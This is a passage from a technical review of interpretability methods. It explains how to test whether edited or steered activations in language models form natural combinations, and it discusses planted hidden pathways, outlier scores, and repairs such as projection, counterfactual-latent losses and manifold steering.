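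The tabular counterpart of joint implausibility is the dependency outlier of Steinbuss and Böhm, whose variables keep their own distributions but become independent.

The narrow cloud shows what scores to expect. Suppose the natural points follow the cloud and the planted points have the same two distributions but no correlation. With the exact distributions known, the AUROCs are:

| Score | AUROC |
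|---|---|
| Sum of the coordinates' log densities | 0.57 |
| D² | 0.82 |
| Squared PCA residual, first component kept | 0.86 |
| Dependence term | 0.88 |

No score can do better than 0.88 here, because some planted points happen to be ordinary combinations. The sum of log densities does slightly better than 0.5 only because correlated coordinates are more often close to 0 together, which makes a typical natural point look a little more ordinary. COPOD, the detector by Li and colleagues that adds up each variable's tail probabilities, does no better than guessing.

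The dependence term performs best because it ranks points exactly as an ideal classifier would, as we saw with shuffled copies. Steinbuss and Böhm used such a classifier as a reference score, and it found planted outliers more accurately than the exact density of regular points did.

They then tested practical detectors on data modeled on 19 real datasets, with outliers making up 5% of each. The best detector was the local outlier factor (LOF) with 5 neighbours. LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. With 100 neighbours it did little better than guessing, and so did a distance score based on 100 neighbours. That many neighbours can cover so much of a dataset that these scores miss a local gap. The isolation forest, which measures how many random splits of single variables it takes to separate a point from the rest, also did little better than guessing.

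Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, planted the same type of outlier in data modeled on 47 tables and compared 14 detectors that use no labels. The distance to a near neighbour ranked first and LOF second, ahead of a PCA detector and three detectors, including COPOD, that treat each variable separately. Most detectors given some labeled outliers still did worse than the neighbour distance. Han and colleagues suggest that a limited number of labeled examples can't represent every way an outlier can be unusual.

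COPOD's good average on ordinary outliers is therefore a poor guide to how it handles combinations. Horváth, Kovács and colleagues (2019), in *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data*, do use the dependence between variables. From d variables they select d − 1 pairs that together preserve as much information about the joint distribution as possible, then fit a copula to each pair. Their score would flag (2, −2) and identify the pair responsible. It would miss the impossible sign triples in the product example because every pair there is independent.

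These benchmarks have two gaps for scoring activations. Neither tests the Mahalanobis distance, so for that score we have only calculations like those in the table above. Both also exclude tables with very many variables, because fitting the copula takes too much computation. Han and colleagues left their ten image and text datasets, which have 512 or 768 variables, out of this experiment.

*Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) partly fills the second gap. It uses embeddings from the ADBench collection, which are activations that networks produced on images and texts. The planted anomalies keep each coordinate's distribution but break the dependence between coordinates. The paper's own score did particularly well on the text embeddings, and LOF, a neighbour method, was highly competitive on the image embeddings. So a neighbour method can detect broken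 dependence even among hundreds of coordinates.

However, these anomalies, like shuffled copies, are easier to detect than an edit that breaks a single relationship. Steinbuss and Böhm note that outliers could follow a different dependence instead of none, and that there are infinitely many such dependences.

### Activations built from sparse-autoencoder features

We can also plant an unnatural combination by assembling an activation from the features of a sparse autoencoder, giving each active feature its own strength. If natural activations were just loose collections of features, swapping some features for similar ones shouldn't change the network's response.

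Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this on the second block of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token prompts. They took a natural activation and replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strength. In a more careful version, they also chose new features whose angles to the strongest feature matched those in the original.

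To test whether GPT-2 responds to the synthetic activations as it does to natural ones, they moved a natural activation in small steps towards a synthetic one. At some step, the output of the last layer begins to change quickly. This tends to happen earlier when the target is another natural activation than when it is a random point. They ran 1,000 paths for each type of target and compared the distributions of the step where the output changed fastest, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 if they are identical.

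| Target | Gap from natural targets, steps of fixed length | Gap, steps as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sample with the natural mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random features | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Features matched for how often they are active | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Features matched for frequency and angle | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, matching the angles seems to make the activations much more realistic. But the matched activations were also closer to the starting point, and the change comes earlier when the target is closer. When each step covers 1% of the distance instead, most of the advantage disappears, and the results for random features are closer to those for natural targets than the results for either matched version are. (According to the paper's text, both matched versions did better than random features here, but its table shows the opposite.)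 The angles may matter, but this test can't separate their effect from that of distance.

Giglemiani and colleagues got a clearer answer from a further test. Natural activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, regions where a small disturbance has little effect on the last layer. The test started from each type of activation, moved towards a random point and counted the steps until the last layer had changed by a set amount. Natural activations had the flattest surroundings, so none of the synthetic activations behaved fully like real ones. The synthetic activations with matched angles were about as sensitive as Gaussian samples, and those matched only for frequency were the most sensitive. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors explained little of the difference.

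This doesn't quite prove that the combination was at fault, because each new feature receives the strength of the one it replaced, which may be unusual for the new feature. A cleaner test would shuffle each feature's strengths across natural activations, so that every feature keeps its own distribution. Giglemiani and colleagues also studied one layer of one small model and left the question of which features occur together to future work.

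### Pathways hidden in language models

Liu and Chen ran the most extensive test, planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody knows which edits to an ordinary model succeed for the wrong reason, but the researchers can switch off a planted pathway and see whether an edit still works.

In each of the two main tasks, the model chooses between two words. In the grammar task, it continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the pronoun task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The margin, LD, is the model's score for one word minus its score for the other, so its sign gives the decision. Each edit changes the activation at one token, and it succeeds if the model's decision then matches its decision on a different prompt.

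The pathways lie two or four layers after the edit. Each configuration has 24 planted units, and each unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP (its block of neurons), u is a direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all those prompts and activates only when an edit raises u · x above b.

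The "in-range" family consists of the pathways described earlier that act on 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range on the benchmark prompts. The other three families push new or existing neurons out of their natural ranges.

Liu and Chen ran every edit with the pathways on and off. If an edit succeeds but the decision flips when the pathways are off, they call it a wrong-mechanism success. A score must separate these from the other successful edits.

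### Clamping later neurons

Some of the scores they tested measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones at the site of the edit. They use nearest-neighbour distance, local PCA distance and a Mahalanobis distance computed on 200 principal components, with an added term for what those components leave out. Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead:

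1. For each later MLP neuron and each of the two answers, record the neuron's 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles on natural prompts that lead to that answer.
2. After an edit, run the later layers again and force every neuron back into its range for the answer the edit produced. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped values of the one before.
3. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

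The formula is

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD| on natural prompts

Suppose the median natural margin is 4, and an edit produces a margin of 5 that falls to 1 after clamping. The loss is 4, so HPC is 1. Activity outside the natural ranges contributed 4 of the edit's margin of 5, which is as much as a typical natural margin.

Clamping treats each neuron separately, so, like any range check, it leaves an unnatural combination unchanged if every value is in range. Two variants first project each layer's neuron values onto a flat subspace. One uses the principal components that explain 99% of the variance in natural runs with the same answer, up to 256 of them. The other applies PCA to the 30 nearest natural vectors with that answer. Projection can change a combination even if every neuron is in range. In the narrow cloud, for example, projecting (2, −2) onto the first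 principal component gives (0, 0).

### Results for in-range pathways

When pathways pushed neurons out of range, plain clamping worked well, with average AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. The next table shows the averages for in-range pathways among successful edits. "Later-layer residual" is the distance between the later neuron values and the natural PCA subspace, averaged over layers, without any clamping.

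| Model and task | Nearest neighbour at the site | Mahalanobis at the site | Later-layer residual | Clamping | PCA projection, then clamping | Local projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, grammar | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, grammar | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
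| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, grammar | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

(The local PCA distance at the site never differs from the nearest-neighbour result by more than 0.02.)

Clamping alone does much worse here than with the other pathways, although it often scores above 0.5. This may be because the pathways keep each neuron within its range over all prompts, while the test uses its range for one answer, which can be narrower. Projection helps on both Pythia models and on Qwen's grammar task. No method works reliably on Qwen's pronoun task, where only six of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

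GPT-2's grammar task is the exception, with an average AUROC of 0.94 for plain clamping across two configurations, which had 134 wrong-mechanism successes in total. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when Liu and Chen scored all edits instead of only successful ones, and counted an edit as positive if the pathways supplied more than half of its margin. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some of the AUROCs for successful edits by as much as 0.21, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

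The later-layer residual and the projection tests use similar subspaces, but the residual measures only how unusual the neuron values are, while the projection tests measure how much the decision depends on what was unusual. Outside GPT-2's grammar task, the residual is between 0.35 and 0.58. Dilution may partly explain these values, since the residual is computed over all the neurons in a layer and then averaged over layers.

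### What the low site scores don't show

The results in the table don't show that nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances can't detect joint implausibility. The experiment's labels record whether the decision depended on a planted pathway, not whether the edited activation was a natural combination at its own site. The combination that Liu and Chen made unnatural involves neurons in later layers, which these distances don't measure.

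An edit can activate a pathway even when the activations at the edited site look natural. The threshold b is 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value on the benchmark prompts, which follow a few templates, so a new natural sentence might also exceed it. An edit can also break a relationship at the site that the later layers don't use. A distance that detects this break is correct, but it counts as a false alarm under these labels.

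Suppose a detector could identify joint implausibility at the site perfectly. Suppose also that 20% of wrong-mechanism successes and 60% of the other successes were jointly implausible there. With these invented shares, the detector's AUROC for identifying wrong-mechanism successes would be only 0.30, about the same as many of the real results.

Liu and Chen suggest that some pathways push the decision in the same direction as the edit, so a small, typical-looking edit is enough to change it. They suggest that edits that succeed through the model's normal computation often need to be larger, which moves the activations farther from natural ones. This would explain why many of the distances are below 0.5.

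An experiment with a small artificial network supports the same interpretation. Some of its edits moved the activation away from the natural activations in directions that had no effect on the output. At the threshold that caught 90% of the edits relying on planted pathways, the site distances also flagged 93–100% of these harmless edits.

The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that a site distance can't show whether an edit worked through the normal mechanism. We have to plant a bad combination at the site to test whether the distance can detect one there.

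### What a clean result in an ordinary model means

Planted cases also help interpret a test that finds nothing. Liu and Chen used plain clamping with a threshold of HPC > 1 to check models without planted pathways. They ran the same check on known wrong-mechanism successes as a positive control to measure how many real cases it would find.

| Model | Out-of-range pathways: share caught (pronouns, grammar) | In-range pathways: share caught (pronouns, grammar) |
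|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90.1%, 80.0% | 0.0%, 1.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93.2%, 92.3% | 2.6%, 0.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 94.0%, 89.7% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3%, 86.8% | 0.0%, 0.7% |

The rate for GPT-2's grammar task is only 1.5% here, although its AUROC was 0.94. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if most wrong-mechanism successes have an HPC of 0.3 and most others have 0, the AUROC is high but a threshold of 1 catches almost nothing. A lower threshold might have caught many of them, with some false alarms.

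The control matters most for the results on unmodified models, where the check flagged at most 0.8% of ordinary successful edits. Restricted DAS is a more demanding case, since it could use neither the direction it would normally find nor the main direction of variation. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 841 times on the grammar task, and the check flagged none of those edits. If real pathways resemble the planted ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of these successes relied on neurons outside their ranges. But the check also flagged none of the 836 successes that relied on planted in-range pathways in the same model and task. It would therefore probably have flagged few or none of the 841 even if all of them had relied on unnatural combinations of in-range values.

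Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. The restricted search's suspicious cases in this model all occurred at the final token, and they included 10 of 71 successes on the pronoun task when the search excluded one principal component. The neurons involved are normally active but were driven outside their usual ranges. The local PCA distance of these cases at the site was also 2.5 to 7 times that of full patches, so a site distance would have flagged them too. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway. Later layers may also compensate when clamping changes their input, which can distort the measured loss.

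The check can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token position, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer.

### Building a test for your own score

Natural activations are easy to collect, so anyone can plant unnatural combinations at the site they intend to edit. The following procedure works for scores computed on whole activations or on probe readings.

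1. Split the documents into three groups. Fit the score on activations from the first, set the threshold on the second and build the test cases from the third.
2. Shuffle each coordinate across the test activations. This breaks every dependence, so a score that misses these cases is unlikely to notice a subtler break.
3. Swap a block of coordinates between two test activations and leave the rest alone. Choose blocks of several sizes, from one coordinate to half of the vector, to see how small a violation the score can detect.
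4. Swap probe readings in the same way. If the rows of W are the weights of linear probes, and z and y are two test activations, the smallest change that gives z the readings of y is

   z′ = z + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(Wy − Wz)

When the readings of z′ all come from one other activation, they are a natural combination, and only their fit with the rest of the activation is in doubt. To test the combination of readings, each reading should come from a different activation. The test should also include whole activations copied from other inputs. These are natural, so they should pass, however far they are from the activations they replace. A score that flags them is probably measuring the size of the change. The results should include the share of planted cases above the threshold as well as the AUROC.

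The formula in step 4 requires that no probe's weights be a combination of the others'.

Many random swaps are harmless, including about half of those in the narrow cloud. Choosing pairs whose z₁ values differ by at least 2 fixes this, but it also selects more extreme values than usual. Swapping in both directions and comparing the results with the same pairs before the swap controls for this. Both groups then contain exactly the same values of every coordinate, so any difference between them can come only from the combinations. This exact match applies to swapped coordinates, but swapping readings can push individual coordinates out of range and so needs a separate range check.

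The last step matters because a score with a good AUROC can still have a low detection rate. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, D² separates activations with the broken correlation from natural ones with an AUROC of about 0.89. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses nearly three quarters of the activations with the broken correlation. With 200 planted cases, the detection rate is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

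The planted cases should also resemble the edits we want to judge. If an edit changes two readings by one standard deviation each, a test that swaps in half of another input's activation will make the score look too good. Swaps that change the same readings by similar amounts make a better test.

If we train a classifier to recognise shuffled activations and test it on new ones made the same way, a high AUROC shows only that it learned to recognise shuffling. Steinbuss and Böhm warn of a similar bias when a detector based on vine copulas is tested on data generated from a vine copula. A classifier trained on shuffled activations should therefore be tested on swapped blocks, and one trained on swapped blocks should be tested on swaps of readings or combinations of features that it hasn't seen. Similarly, if we use planted cases to choose among scores or adjust their settings, the final test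 should use a type of planted case that we didn't use for those decisions.

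## Deciding whether a flagged edit matters, and repairing it

If a well-tested score flags an edited activation, that activation is unusual for the network. An unusual activation can ruin an experiment or make no difference, depending on how the later layers process it and what the researcher wants to conclude. When it matters, researchers can make the edit more natural in several ways, each of which has drawbacks.

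### Differences that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues divide departures from natural activations into harmless and pernicious ones. In the simplest harmless case, the edit adds a vector v that the next layer cancels. If that layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v can't affect anything computed from the product.

The same idea applies to the rest of the network. Let ψ be the function that the remaining layers compute, and let X be a set of activations. A vector v is in the behavioural null space if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

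Some unseen combinations are also harmless because later layers don't respond to the change. Suppose that, in the narrow-cloud example, the later layers use only the sign of z₂. Changing (2, 2) to (2, 0.5) then doesn't affect the output, even though z₂ is 4.5 standard deviations below its expected value given z₁ = 2. Changing (2, 2) to (2, −2) would affect the output, because the sign of z₂ changes.

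Even a vector in the null space can matter for some purposes. It can change the individual products inside a matrix multiplication without changing their sum, which would mislead someone studying a single weight. It can also change an intermediate layer without changing the final output. Researchers sometimes add such a vector on purpose, to test whether the network ignores it.

### A silent unit that flips a decision

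The pernicious cases involve hidden pathways. The toy example of a mean-difference edit by Grant and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how one can produce the expected answer. Its four coordinates feed into three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, z₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. The edit adds (½, ½, 0, −½) to each class B activation.

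| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First edited, (½, ½, 1, −½) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second edited, (½, ½, 1, ½) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the decision to class A, but the first does so entirely through u₃, which is 0 for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the decisions would count both as successes.

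The first edited activation is only partly a case of joint implausibility because its fourth coordinate is out of range. Raising that coordinate to 0 turns u₃ off and brings the score back to 0. When every coordinate is in range, u₃ can't flip a decision alone in this network, because any activation that turns it on also turns on u₁ or u₂. But an unnatural combination can still turn u₃ on. For example, copying z₂ from one class A activation into the other can give (1, 1, 1, 0), for which u₃ is 1.

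In the second edited activation, only the combination of values is unnatural. Its three unit values are the same as those of the class A activation (1, 0, 1, 0), so every later layer computes the same result for both. This makes it the harmless edit in this example.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units an edit switches on. This check would catch u₃ here, but it would miss a pathway made up only of units that are often active anyway.

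### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also change the network without any visible effect in the contexts a researcher happens to test. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the toy network with a third class, C, and a number v₄ that comes from the context. The new outputs are:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + v₄ − 1

The largest output wins, and ties go to the class listed first.

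| Activation | Output for A | Output for C | C wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | v₄ − 1 | v₄ > 1.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | v₄ − 1 | v₄ > 1.5 |
| Both class B activations | 0 | v₄ − 1 | v₄ > 1.25 |
| First edited | 0.25 | v₄ − 0.5 | v₄ > 0.75 |
| Second edited | 0.25 | v₄ − 1 | v₄ > 1.25 |

If every test context has v₄ below 0.75, the first edit appears to work perfectly, but at v₄ = 1 the network answers C, which it wouldn't do for any natural activation in that context. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying the edit in several and reporting any departure outside the null space.

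### How harm depends on the claim

Suppose a researcher claims only that adding a certain vector makes a model translate into Spanish. Spanish output in a range of contexts is enough to support this, even if the edited activation is highly unnatural. The same output is weak evidence that the model itself represents the translation task with such an activation.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much these claims can differ. Shih, Winnicki and Darve gave language models ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". They then added a function vector, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correctly paired examples. They tested translation in a Llama model and past tenses in a Qwen model.

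The function vectors were 26 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. They produced 82% of the reference effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. The reference effect came from copying activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones. Copying the natural activation at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of it. The vectors therefore worked without recreating the natural activation at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was strong, so the results don't show how common this is.

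They also test more directly whether a model uses an edited value. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the hidden representation of the current state but left the written text alone. Because the rule for updating the state is known, they could work out the correct next state after the edit. The model gave that state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

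This is much better evidence than a single changed answer, because the edit has to work with moves that the researchers choose afterwards. Most concepts don't have an exact update rule, but we can often run a weaker test by asking several questions whose answers should each change differently.

### A procedure for classifying a departure

Grant and colleagues propose a procedure, called Algorithm 1, for cases where "harmless" simply means having no effect on behaviour:

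1. Find the n natural activations of the target class that are nearest to the edited activation.
2. Compute their mean and their first r principal components.
3. Project the edited activation onto the flat surface that passes through the mean along those components. The vector v runs from the projection to the edited activation.
4. Add v to each natural activation in an evaluation set, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes.
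5. Call v harmless if the largest change is at most a chosen tolerance, and harmful otherwise.

In the toy network, with both class A activations as neighbours and one component, both edited activations project to (½, ½, 1, 0). The vector v is (0, 0, 0, −½) for the first and (0, 0, 0, ½) for the second. Adding the first vector to the four natural activations changes the score by up to 0.5, and adding the second changes it by up to 0.25. With a tolerance below 0.25, both departures therefore count as harmful, even though no later layer can distinguish the second edited activation from a natural one.

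This false alarm occurs because the procedure tests v on other activations, where v can have effects it doesn't have in the edited one. For example, adding (0, 0, 0, ½) to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 1) raises its fourth coordinate to 1.5 and flips the decision.

The procedure can also miss a harmful departure. With r = 3, it misses the impossible triples in the product example for the same reason as the local PCA distance. It computes v = 0 and classifies the departure as harmless, regardless of how the network responds. A dormant change can also go undetected if the evaluation set lacks the context that triggers it. Grant and colleagues warn that the result is only approximate.

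Liu and Chen tested the procedure by adding v to the activations from 32 natural prompts and scoring it by the largest change in the decision margin. In a small artificial network, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful edits flagged only 4% of harmless null-space changes. In the language models with planted pathways, the average AUROC for finding successes that relied on a pathway ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. When the pathway kept every neuron in range, the average AUROC was above 0.5 only on the grammar task in GPT-2 (0.59) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.54). I wouldn't accept an unnatural combination of activations in a language model because this procedure labeled it "harmless".

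### Smaller steps and better directions

To see what different repairs do in the narrow cloud, suppose the original activation is (−2, −2) and a user asks for a z₁ reading of 2. The last column of the table below compares z₂ with its expected value given z₁.

| Edit | Result | z₁ reading | Error in z₂, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest activation with the requested reading | (2, −2) | 2 | 12.5 |
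| Half the step | (0, −2) | 0 | 6.4 |
| Full step, then projection onto the first principal component | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Step along Σw | (2, 1.8) | 2 | 0.3 |

Lowering λ in the probe-based edit shortens the step, which kept more of the edited activations inside the cloud in the plots by Laguna and colleagues. But it doesn't correct a bad direction, so to keep the error in z₂ below 2.5 standard deviations, the edit could cover only about 0.7 of the 4 units the user asked for.

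When an edit's only problem is that it is too strong, a weaker version can still be useful. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how steering strength affects "preference" and "utility" in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt, they used a matched pair of answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them. As steering became stronger, preference rose roughly linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the natural region. Curves derived from that assumption fit the measurements well, but this is indirect evidence.

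The step along Σw in the last row of the table keeps the full reading. We get it by replacing the Euclidean distance in the edit with the Mahalanobis distance. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest step that raises the reading by Δ is then

δ = Δ · Σw / (wᵀΣw)

In the example, Δ is 4 and the step is (4, 3.8). Computing the step requires a good estimate of Σ, and the method doesn't help when natural activations form loops or have holes. The step also changes z₂ almost as much as z₁, so if z₂ represents another concept, we can no longer tell which of the two caused a change in the output. When two concepts always occur together in natural activations, a researcher has to choose between changing one alone and keeping the activation realistic.

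### Projecting onto natural activations

Another repair moves the edited activation to the closest point in a region built from natural activations. The region can be a flat surface through nearby activations, as in Algorithm 1, or their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

In the toy network, the convex hull of class A is the line segment between its two activations. Both edited activations project to the midpoint, (½, ½, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the projection undoes both edits.

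Grant and colleagues go too far when they take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the departure and not from a natural mechanism. The projection also undoes the second edit, which worked through u₁, just as a natural class A activation does. The midpoint is the only point on the segment with a score of 0, and any other point would have been classified as A. The network doesn't treat the midpoint like either of the natural activations it averages, so losing the effect there is only weak evidence about the original edit.

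A gentler approach is to project each small step of the edit instead of its final result. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, do this to erase a concept from an activation:

1. Find the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they vary.
2. Project the probe's gradient onto those directions, and give more weight to directions with more variation.
3. Take a step along the result, no longer than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
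4. Find new natural neighbours and repeat. Retrain the probe on the edited activations every eight rounds, because a new probe may find traces of the concept that the old one missed.

In the narrow cloud, projecting the gradient (1, 0) onto the long axis gives (½, ½), so each step moves along the cloud. Across 119 settings with text and images, Avitan and colleagues found that adding their method to earlier erasure methods removed more of the target concept with little damage to other concepts. They didn't test using it to set a concept to a chosen value.

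They write that the update automatically becomes smaller when little of the gradient lies along the local directions. However, their formula rescales the projected gradient to length 1, so the size of the step doesn't depend on how much of the gradient lies along them. Even when almost none of it does, the edit can still take a full step that barely changes the reading. It makes sense to check how much of the gradient remains after projection.

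The Generative Latent Prior can follow more complicated shapes, though its stronger corrections also preserve less of the edit.

### Training the edit to match natural activations

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its edit, so we can add a preference for natural results to its training. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual-latent loss. For each edit, they collect natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce, and average them to get a target h_CL. The loss for an edited activation ĥ is

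½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. Training changes only the map that DAS uses for the swap, not the network. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight lowered the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations without reducing how often the edit gave the intended answer.

They also applied the loss separately to each subspace that DAS had identified, without the behavioural loss. They tested this on a small ten-class classifier whose simulated activations had two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates.

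| Training | Earth mover's distance | Share of edits with the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual-latent loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The distance here covers only the two meaningful coordinates. Grant and colleagues then trained the edit on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. The counterfactual-latent loss did better than the behavioural loss. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new group.

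The main difficulty is finding natural activations with the target values. If nobody can write an input that has them, there is nothing to average. The average can also be a poor target. If class is the only variable in the toy network, h_CL for class A is the midpoint that scores 0. Including more variables in the description would separate the two class A activations and avoid this. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller departure reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

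### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

Liu and Chen instead penalise what happens after the edit. During DAS training, they compute the later-layer residual from the previous section, using natural runs with the intended answer, and add it to the loss with a weight of 5.

They tested the penalty on GPT-2 with planted pathways. The next table gives results for the pronoun task and the three types of pathway that push neurons out of range. The "restricted" search again can't use the directions that DAS would normally find.

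| Search | Successful edits | Successes that mostly depend on a pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, no penalty | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
| Unrestricted, with penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted, no penalty | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted, with penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

In unrestricted search, the penalty lowers the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points and removes nearly all reliance on pathways. In restricted search, it reduces the number of successes, but nearly all the remaining ones are still wrong, probably because the restriction removes the natural solution, leaving no better solution to find. A penalty can therefore help a search find a natural mechanism when one is available, but a success under the penalty doesn't prove that one was available.

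These results also provide little evidence about joint implausibility, because when the planted pathway kept all neurons in range, unrestricted search didn't rely on it even without the penalty, so there was nothing to repair. Liu and Chen have tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Following a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, an edit can follow the curve instead of cutting across it. Wurgaft and colleagues call this manifold steering. For the days of the week, which form a loop, they reduce the activations to 64 principal components, average them for each day and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages in order. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they move the activation along the curve in small steps.

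They measured how natural the model's output probabilities were along the way. Lower numbers mean the probabilities were closer to those the model gives without an edit.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve was about 2.8 times better on average. It requires labels for every class and advance knowledge of how the classes are arranged, such as in a loop or a line.

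*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with less favourable results. For weekdays, the naturalness score was 0.1011 for the fitted curve and 0.1014 for the straight line, a negligible difference. At the end of the path, each method made the target day the model's top answer for only 29% of pairs.

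Oozeer and colleagues blame how these two methods insert the new activation. Both methods replace the 64 principal components but keep the rest of the original activation. This is another form of copying coordinates, so the two parts may not fit together even when the 64 components lie exactly on the curve.

Oozeer and colleagues' own method replaces the whole activation and uses the model's output probabilities to learn which changes matter, without needing a label for each prompt. It made the target day the top answer for 76% of pairs. Its intermediate outputs were about 12 times more natural than the other methods' on weekdays and 2.4 times more natural on months. On letters and ages, which have more classes, its outputs were less natural than those of both other methods. Oozeer and colleagues point out that the other methods' outputs looked natural there partly because those methods hardly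 steered the model.

All these scores measure outputs. A path can give natural outputs while the activations themselves are unusual, so the activations need a separate check.

### Measuring again after a repair

An edit that does nothing passes every realism test, so we need to measure both the concept readings and the realism after a repair.

A newly trained probe is better for the readings than the one that guided the edit, because the optimiser may have exploited the first probe's mistakes. The concepts the user didn't want to change need checking too, especially after a step along Σw.

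The realism score should be one that the repair didn't optimise. Projecting an activation onto principal components always makes its PCA residual 0, but a different score can reveal a problem. Suppose we project a typical Gaussian activation with 4,096 coordinates onto the first 100 components. This removes nearly all of its ordinary variation, so its D² falls from about 4,096 to about 100, which is 44 standard deviations below the natural average.

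If no repair can keep the requested readings and produce a natural combination of values, it is better to run the experiment on a real input with the desired concept values than to keep editing. If no such input exists, the edit can still show how the network responds to an artificial state, but not how it normally uses the concept.
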